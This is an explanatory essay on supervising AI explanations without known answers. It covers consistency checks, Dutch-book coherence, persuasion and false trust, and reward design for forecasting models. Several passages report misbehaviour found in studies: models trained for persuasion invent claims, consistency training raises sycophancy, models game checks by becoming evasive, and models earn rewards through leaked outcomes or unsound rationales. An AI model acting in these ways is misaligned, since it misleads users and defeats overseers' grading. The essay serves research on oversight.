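# Supervising AI explanations when nobody knows the right answer

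## What is missing when there is no known answer

A rationale is the written explanation that a person or an AI model gives for an answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write rationales, either as working before the answer or as a justification after it. Developers need to grade these rationales, both to train a model and to find out whether the training worked. They usually do this using questions with known answers. Forecasts, open scientific questions and tasks beyond human ability have no known answers, so people have to judge the explanation by other means. Researchers treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems when the truth is hard or impossible to obtain.

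### How training uses a known answer

A gold label is an answer that people accept as correct and use to train models or grade other answers. For a maths problem whose label is 42, the model makes several attempts, each with some working and a final number. A program compares each final number with 42 and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training adjusts the model to increase this reward, which makes text like that of the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes grading only the final answer as checking the destination and skipping the path.

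The label can also come from a program or a proof checker. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) counts both, alongside reference answers, among the sources of the most reliable rewards. Code, for instance, either passes its tests or fails them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that when a model's answer is compared with a reference answer, the model may solve the problem and still fail because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. STaR, a method from 2022, makes more direct use of rationales. The model writes many of them, and the developers train it on those that end in a correct answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that even this method needs only a yes-or-no check of the answer.

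Neither method checks the working. Two attempts that end in 42 earn the same reward even if one is a valid derivation and the other contains two mistakes that happen to cancel out. Good working makes a right answer more likely, so the reward might improve the working indirectly. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 reasoning tasks, mainly with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They cut the model's working short at successive points to see whether its answer changed, which would mean that the answer depended on the working. They also gave the working to a second model, once with the question and once without, to see whether it reached the same answer both times.

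Training raised accuracy, but in 19 of the 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the working, and in 17 the working became less sufficient on its own. On a task that involved flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, the model could get more answers right while its working shrank to a vague plan. Dependence and sufficiency both rose reliably where accuracy increased by more than 50 points, so rewarding answers sometimes improves the working too. The models were small, and most of the tasks were puzzles that a model can learn to solve without writing anything down.

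### Three ways to lack a label

A forecast has no label because the answer doesn't exist yet. If a model in December 2026 puts the chance of a German recession in 2027 at 20%, nobody can grade the forecast until the economic figures are published. Most forecasting questions eventually resolve, and the forecasts can then be graded with a standard measure, the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If Germany avoids a recession, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

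Calibration is the match, across many forecasts, between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 70% chance is well calibrated if about 70 of them occur. A forecaster who quotes the historical average every time can be well calibrated but not very informative. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. According to Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, such rules favour forecasts that are both calibrated and sharp, meaning that they commit to probabilities near 0 or 1 where the evidence allows. Neither calibration nor the Brier score takes the forecaster's rationale into account. Xu and colleagues also note that a forecasting system can write coherent steps and then a conclusion that the steps do not support, and that this is especially hard to catch while the outcome is unknown.

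An open research question may well have a right answer, but nobody knows it. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light waves travel through a medium, the luminiferous aether. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses this case to illustrate how unreliable scientists' judgement has been. Anyone who had used the consensus of 1880 as the reference answer would have trained a model to give fluent explanations of the properties of a medium that does not exist.

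On superhuman tasks, a model does better than the people who would have to check it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as an example. Anyone can see which engine won a game, but even a grandmaster can't reliably judge whether its twenty-third move was the best one available, because the engine plays better than any grandmaster. So there is a label for the whole game but none for the single decision that a rationale would explain.

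### A proof and a research plan

An unsolved problem can still have a usable label. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, was open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

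No one had to know the proof beforehand. A checker returns yes or no for any candidate proof, and a developer can turn that result into a reward.

Suppose a laboratory has money for one project and must choose between studying how models store facts and building better tests of honesty. No program can take the two proposals and return the better one. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of task fuzzy, as opposed to crisp, because it is hard even to specify what a good output would be, and reasonable experts may disagree. Hindsight is of limited help, since the laboratory sees how the chosen project turned out but never sees how the other would have. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers reward models for human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

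### Sound, faithful, useful, persuasive

Even with a label for the answer, we would still have to decide what makes a rationale good. It might be sound, meaning that its evidence and steps support its conclusion. It might be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led the model to the answer. Or it might be useful, meaning that it helps a reader judge the answer better or act more sensibly.

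An explanation can easily be sound, faithful or useful without being the other two. Suppose a passenger pastes her booking into a chatbot and asks whether tomorrow's ferry will sail. The model answers no because of the ship's name, *Storm Petrel*, on the second line of the booking, but she can't see that this is the reason. The model might support its answer with twelve pages of raw wave data showing that the harbour's rules require the ship to stay in port. That explanation is sound, but it has nothing to do with why the model answered no, and the passenger can't make sense of it. "Something on the second line of your booking tipped me towards no" would be faithful, but it doesn't support the answer or tell her anything about the ferry. The model might also write, "Ferries never sail in an east wind, so look at the harbour noticeboard at six." The rule is false and played no part in the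 answer, but the advice is useful because the noticeboard is the one place where she can find out whether the ferry will sail.

Real cases are nearly as lopsided. The checks on the Riemann proof establish that the code proves the statement, but they do not explain the proof, as Torres (2026) remarks in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge released no explanatory paper. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he then admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". So the proof's soundness is beyond serious doubt, but human readers have so far learned very little from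 it.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to observe, in people as well as in machines. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which experimenters secretly switched the results of people's choices, and the people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. The paper itself is about models that explain human decisions. A model may predict a decision correctly and give an explanation informed by psychology, but neither shows that the explanation identifies the real cause.

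The terms also overlap in practice. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) gives raters a checklist that combines faithfulness and soundness, because its faithfulness question is whether the model's actual computation "or the provided evidence" supports the rationale. The checklist treats plausibility separately, as whether a rationale sounds right regardless of truth. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes a plausible response from a faithful one.

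Plausibility matters because, without a label, the reward has to come from a judge, meaning a person or model that grades an answer or rationale without having the correct answer. Suppose the chatbot had written that the ferry's captain, after thirty years at sea, has never taken passengers out in conditions like tomorrow's. The captain is invented and the sentence helps nobody, but it is persuasive, and a judge who can't check the facts may well give it the top grade.

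There is some evidence that readers do respond this way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to exam problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them as correct, while those who also read explanations arguing for the answers accepted 66.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. Their own figures are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Acceptance rose from 60.9% to 75.0% for correct answers and by only a few points for wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among participants who saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 participants, so I would not rely heavily on any of these differences.

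Other studies have similar findings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and their AI teammates. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question predicted that an AI answer was right, but the players trusted quotations and surface similarity. Participants in a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated explanations as helpful, but reported using them only slightly more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), experimenters told a model to defend a given answer "no matter what", and its rationales made wrong answers seem more plausible to people.

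Training a model to persuade can make it invent more claims. The experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims per game rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose that reward on purpose, but rewarding a judge's approval can become close to rewarding persuasion alone when the judge cannot check the model's claims.

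### The label is missing twice

Without known answers, a developer has no labels for training a model or for testing whether the training worked. Suppose she finds a way to reward good rationales without labels and trains a model with it. To check whether the model improved, she would normally compare its answers with gold labels on new questions, but there are none. She could have the judges who supplied the reward evaluate the model, but their approval would show only that it had learned to please them.

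Most experiments therefore use surrogate tasks, whose answers the experimenters know but withhold from the model and the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. One is a task that a specialist can check but a layperson cannot. Laypeople act as the judges, and the specialist's verdict is the hidden label. The other is a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. Both let researchers count how often a method leads to the right answer, but they differ from the real problem in that somebody was able to find the answer.

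Researchers have proposed six main ways to supervise a rationale without the label:

- Ask the model related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true together, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions and forecasts.
- Derive predictions from the rationale and see whether they come true.
- Have experts grade the rationale, with some procedure for handling their disagreements.
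- Score people and models on how well their reports predict one another's, under rules meant to make honest reporting pay best.
- Train a strong model on labels from a less able supervisor, in the hope that it will draw on what it already knows and outdo its teacher.
- Let models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, on the theory that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

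## Checking whether answers are consistent with one another

Suppose the model that put the chance of a German recession in 2027 at 20% also puts the chance of a recession in 2027 or 2028 at 15%. The longer period contains the shorter one, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one answer must be wrong, and a reader who knows nothing about the German economy can see this today, without a gold label.

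A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with one another. The checker only needs to understand how the questions are related, which is usually much easier than answering them, so the method can work even when the model is far better at the task than the checker. A failure is also hard to dispute, because people may disagree with an expert's grade but not about whether 15% is less than 20%.

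### From chess boards to bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues state the idea generally. The checker chooses inputs that satisfy some relation P, which a person can verify. If P holds among the inputs, some relation Q must hold among the true answers, whatever they are. In the recession example, P is "the second event includes the first" and Q is "the second probability is at least as high". If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. A single counterexample is enough to show that the model is inconsistent, but proving that it satisfies Q on every possible input is usually infeasible.

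"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" (2023) tested whether AI systems of the time gave consistent answers. One was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the scores of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the engine's own recommended move.

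Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. A genetic algorithm that searched for positions where the engine's evaluations were inconsistent found up to nine times as many large failures.

The language models of 2023 did much worse than the chess engine. On the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo missed by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of cases. The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Its failure rate on the negation check fell to 2.9%, but its failure rate on paraphrased questions rose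 from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the improvement did not carry over to the other check.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo was asked whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with their criminal records altered. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Few lawyers would say that an extra felony should help a suspect get bail, even if they disagreed about whether that suspect deserved it.

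### Putting a price on a contradiction

A forecaster who says 48% on one run and 50% on the next is inconsistent, but that is too small a difference to justify discarding the forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that grows with the size of the contradiction and can be compared across different kinds of checks. The paper treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculates how much a rival could be sure of winning by betting against them.

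The bets use a logarithmic score. Suppose the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the rival gives it p. If the event happens, the rival gains log p − log 0.6. If it doesn't, the rival gains log(1 − p) − log 0.4. The rival loses when its probability was further from the outcome than the forecaster's.

Now suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and also 0.6 to its negation. The rival answers 0.5 to both.

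- If the event happens, the rival loses 0.182 on the event, since log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 0.223 on the negation, since log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The total is a gain of about 0.041.
- If the event doesn't happen, the two amounts change places and the total is again about 0.041.

The rival could instead answer 0.6 and 0.4, which would gain 0.405 if the event happened but lose 0.405 if it didn't. Answering 0.5 to both gives the largest guaranteed gain, 0.041. The arbitrage measure is this guaranteed gain, which is zero when the forecasts are consistent.

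Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing when their measure of inconsistency reaches 0.01, which is roughly its value when a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their value is about 0.057 because a logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. By this standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs drawn from forecasting websites.

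To test whether consistency is related to accuracy, the researchers compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on questions that had already resolved. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation for four of the ten checks and for all ten combined.

| Check | What must hold | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
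|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

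The conditional check is a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions, while the negation check is a good guide on only one. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional check correlated clearly more strongly with Brier scores than MMLU did, but the researchers tested only a limited range of forecasters and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

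### Repairing an inconsistent forecast

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test this. It asks a base model a question and a logically related one, works out the rival's best answers, and returns the rival's answer to the original question. In the example above, it would return 0.5 instead of 0.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the system used, and repeating the procedure made them more consistent still. But they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

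The worked example suggests why. The rival's guaranteed gain is a total over both answers, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. Moving that answer from 0.6 to 0.5 improves its Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, but worsens it from 0.16 to 0.25 if it does. We can tell from the arithmetic that the two answers conflict, but not which one deserves more trust.

The model's reasoning may show which of two inconsistent forecasts to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that collects forecasts and reasoning for a cluster of related questions, then examines the reasoning when it reconciles the forecasts. This improved both consistency and accuracy. For example, if one forecast relied on a recent poll and the other on a misread date, it would make sense to change only the second.

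Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model, OpenForecaster, for correct and well-calibrated forecasts of news events, but never for consistency. They ran the ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. Their detailed results show a fall of 15% in the arbitrage measure and of 4% in a second, statistical measure of inconsistency. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, which the detailed results don't support. Violations on a check of joint events fell by 75%, but negation violations rose by 46%.

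### Testing everything the answers imply

A forecaster can pass some consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. A longer list of checks would catch this forecaster but might miss a cleverer one.

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 removes the need for a list. It states that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, which is a collection of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a calculation. They list the events and divide the possible futures into the finest outcomes that those events distinguish. A linear programme, a standard method of optimisation,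 then finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit when the stakes add up to at most 1.

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its negation, a bettor's best plan is to bet half a unit against each. The bettor collects 0.3 twice and pays out 0.5 on whichever one happens, for a certain profit of 0.1. Each probability would also have to move by 0.1 to reach the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar prove that, in general, the profit equals the largest change to any single probability when the forecasts are made coherent in the way that keeps that change as small as possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% is incoherent if the list includes three mutually exclusive events, because their probabilities add up to 1.5.

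The experiment tested 15 models on the next day's returns of individual stocks, with 14 events for each stock and a separate session for each question. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave largely the same order as ranking them by guaranteed profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are and weaken the comparison.

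In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the forecasts less coherent, sometimes by a factor of ten. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five runs. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. A checker who wants to know how a model behaves with ordinary users therefore has to ask the related questions in separate sessions. The calculation also worked on returns two, five and ten years ahead, which can't be labelled until those years have passed.

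*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. De Finetti's result is a representation theorem, which states that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective would explain it. Because of the "if and only if", if a set of answers obeys the rules, no further test of those answers can show that the model is irrational by that standard.

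Afriat's theorem tests whether spending decisions are consistent with one another. Suppose a model with a budget buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, and later, at new prices, buys B when A would have cost less. No stable set of preferences explains both purchases. Andrews bases the penalty on how much the budgets in the calculation would have to shrink for such conflicts to disappear. A third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, tests whether one set of beliefs and one attitude to money could explain all of a model's investments when their returns depend on an uncertain event. Andrews proposes using these penalties in evaluation and training, but only alongside other signals, because a perfectly coherent model may still have terrible beliefs and aims.

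### Bringing the reasons into the check

None of the checks described so far requires a rationale, so a model could attach an irrelevant one to each of its forecasts and get the same score. To test the rationale, the checker has to include it in the comparison.

One way to check a rationale is to work out what answer its reasons imply. Suppose the rationale for the recession forecast puts the chance of an energy shock at 30%, and the chance of a recession at 50% with the shock and 10% without it. The implied chance of a recession is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If the model's answer is 40%, the rationale doesn't support it, whether or not a recession comes. Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check uses the same arithmetic, but they ask for each probability in a separate question instead of reading it from a rationale. A checker could do both, to see whether the model still gives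 the energy shock a 30% chance when asked about it separately. Many rationales contain no such numbers, though, and a model could choose its answer first and then pick figures that produce it.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as consistency between a model's explanation of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. To test this, a checker changes the factor that the explanation presents as decisive and asks again. If the model wrote that tomorrow's ferry won't sail because of a gale, the checker can repeat the question with a forecast of calm weather. If the model still said the ferry wouldn't sail, that would count against its explanation, but it would not reveal the real cause, which might be the ship's name. The test also doesn't show whether the reason is a good one. A model that ruled out every sailing on an even date, and openly gave that as its reason, would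 pass.

Other checks track how a belief changes during reasoning. Someone who weighs evidence fairly can't predict which way it will move their belief, because if they could, they should have changed it already. So over many questions, the starting belief should not predict the change that follows. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to estimate a model's belief at successive steps of its reasoning, then fits a line relating each change to the belief before it. The slope of the line is the score. With a slope of 0.04, a belief that is 50 percentage points higher before a step moves upwards by 2 points more, on average, in that step.

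The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step, so reasoning tended to strengthen the models' first opinions. On the forecasting questions, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. One would expect the opposite if the first opinions were too cautious and the reasoning was correcting them. The slope can be calculated without labels and concerns the reasoning, but it describes a whole batch of questions, so it can't identify which rationale went wrong.

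To check a single rationale, *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a judge model to decide whether the explanation a model gave after its answer matches the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This can catch a model that guessed and then presented the guess as a careful derivation. But the check only compares two texts, and the earlier one may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer either.

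### Rejecting answers and certifying them

A consistent set of answers can be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly coherent but who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A physicist in 1880 could have answered many questions about the luminiferous aether without contradiction and given supporting reasons for each answer. Majority voting among repeated answers to one question can fail similarly when the answers share a mistake.

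Fluri and colleagues reply that checks are meant to reject models, not certify them. They compare this to software testing, where "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". The reply is fair as far as evaluation goes, because a developer who finds that a model contradicts itself on bail decisions has learned something important, even if she would have learned little from a pass.

Rejecting answers as inconsistent is justified only if the questions are related in the way the checker thinks they are. A careful forecaster could reasonably give different probabilities to a recession "by 2027" and a recession "before 2027", even though these may look like two wordings of one question. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some bad ones. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write and verify the related questions, so some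 apparent contradictions may be errors in the test.

The reply is much weaker when developers use consistency as a reward, because training then favours whatever passes the check, and a pass therefore counts in the model's favour. Internal coherence maximization, a method for drawing out what a strong model knows, relies on consistency in much the same way. Pres and colleagues support training for consistency, but they warn that a model could pass the check by becoming so guarded that it never says anything it might contradict. They recommend also rewarding helpful and specific answers.

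In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods of consistency training to 108 open models with deliberately induced faults. Most of the methods trained the model on its own selected or revised answers. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how it is graded, but it tended to increase sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

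Africa and Mani hypothesise that pressure towards consistency weakens intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones. They also prove that, when a method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Generating more candidates never reduces this effect. In their experiments, training a model on its own unselected answers produced much of the improvement in the less stable faults, but choosing and revising answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Rewarding consistency does not discourage a model from agreeing with every user's wrong sum, because that behaviour is consistent.

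## Judging a rationale by what it predicts

The theory of the luminiferous aether had a measurable consequence, so an experiment could expose a mistake that a consistency check would not have. If the Earth moves through the aether, light should travel at different speeds in different directions. Michelson and Morley could look for this difference without knowing the right theory of light, and they didn't find it.

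The best argument for judging rationales by their predictions is that people can often check a few of those predictions even when they can't check the main claim. Any rationale that makes a claim about the world implies that some things will happen and others won't. Suppose a model forecasts a German recession in 2027 because factories are about to lose orders. Germany publishes figures for factory orders every month, so a reader can check that reason long before anyone knows whether the recession has come. The figures come from outside the model, so confident prose and invented facts can't improve the result, as they might if a judge were rating the rationale. A reader can also test a model's account of its own behaviour by using it to predict the model's answers to altered questions.

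The method is only as good as the link between the rationale and the prediction. Falling orders would also fit a rationale based on high interest rates, so they would not show which explanation was right.

### Waiting for the event

The simplest prediction to check is the forecast itself. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.8, she scores 0.04 or 0.64, and her expected score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. In general, reporting q when the true chance is p gives an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q equals p.

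The penalty for exaggerating is small, and chance can easily hide it. On each question, the rival does better by 0.05 if the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. He loses 0.01 per question on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0917. The average loss equals two standard errors when 0.01 = 2 × 0.0917/√n, where n is the number of questions, so n is about 336. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. If the rival reported 0.75 instead of 0.8, it would take about 1,344 questions.

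The calculation also assumes the questions are independent, which real ones often aren't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one candidate would win had a fair chance of an excellent score across all of them. When many models compete, the winner may therefore be an overconfident one that guessed right. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

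### Training on outcomes

A developer who trains a model on outcomes needs a reward that rises as the forecast improves. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 minus the Brier score as the reward. As with gold labels, training reinforces both the better-rewarded answers and whatever reasoning came before them.

The answer to many forecasting questions is a name instead of a yes or no, so the model has to give both an answer and its confidence in it. The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could give an answer that was sure to be wrong, report a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds one point for a correct answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing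 the most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

The tests of this reward used questions with known answers. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a model trained only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its success rate by 37 percentage points on average. A model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.03 and almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%).

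Chandak and colleagues applied this approach to news events with OpenForecaster. They considered waiting for events too slow, so they used past events, relying on the fact that a model learns nothing new once its training ends. Language models wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. The researchers mostly avoided yes-or-no questions, because a model with bad reasoning can still get those right half the time. After the first rounds of selection, more than 40% of the remaining questions contained the answer in their text, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. After editing and filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

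With the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, probably because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.1² = 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. When Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, the expected reward for such a guess rose to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

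They tested the finished model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model many times its size, although some of the larger models named the right answer more often.

OpenForecaster worked from articles selected by a separate system, but two studies from October 2026 trained models to find their own evidence. Afifi and colleagues took 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and let a model search the web before forecasting. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions, its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four commercial models compared.

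Afifi and colleagues present this as beating the frontier models, but a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the market's own prices scored 0.189. The trained model's lead was largest on the 104 questions that had divided the bettors most, but it scored 0.274 on them, which is also worse than answering 50% every time.

One of their published examples shows how little the score can depend on the rationale. In a forecast dated 11 June 2026, the model considered whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. It found an article from August 2024 and reasoned about what Trump might do if he won that year's election. It put the chance at 20%. The question resolved as no, so the forecast got an excellent Brier score of 0.04 and would have earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 in training.

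In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get more training from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates before the outcome. Their 1,028 events produced 3,965 forecasts. They add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. This means their scores aren't comparable with those above. Training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680.

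A model trained on the same events with only one date each reached 0.668 on the first benchmark, so the extra dates helped. The crowd of bettors still forecast better than any model. Several forecasts of one election all depend on a single result, so extra dates do little to reduce the number of events needed to tell two forecasters apart.

Ye and colleagues also tested what the model had learned. They asked other models to forecast from the articles it had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved these models' scores by 0.011 to 0.012. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. But it also did better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of the improvement came from setting more sensible probabilities in general, not from reasoning better about the evidence.

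A common step in this kind of training can remove the model's incentive to give honest probabilities. The training compares several attempts at the same question, and many developers divide the rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the right probability is 0.7 and all the attempts are close to it. Their rewards vary more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division reduces the non-events' effect on the model more. According to Ye and colleagues' formula, this pushes the model towards about 0.85. In their experiments, the division made the forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. Chandak and colleagues had also left this step out.

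All these rewards depend on the forecast alone. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, count this among the main difficulties of training forecasters, because a model can earn the reward without reasoning properly. They propose also scoring its answers to related questions. In the recession example, the developer could also score the model's forecasts of factory orders, so a model that was right about the recession for the wrong reason would lose points. This would come much closer to judging the rationale, but it is only a proposal. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their work because it is unclear how to grade them.

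### When the outcome leaks into the test

Because live tests can take months or years, most researchers use backtests. They choose questions that have already resolved and try to keep the outcomes from the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. The outcome may be in the evidence the model receives or in its training data. Either way, the model can get an excellent score with a worthless rationale.

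The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used forecasting set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

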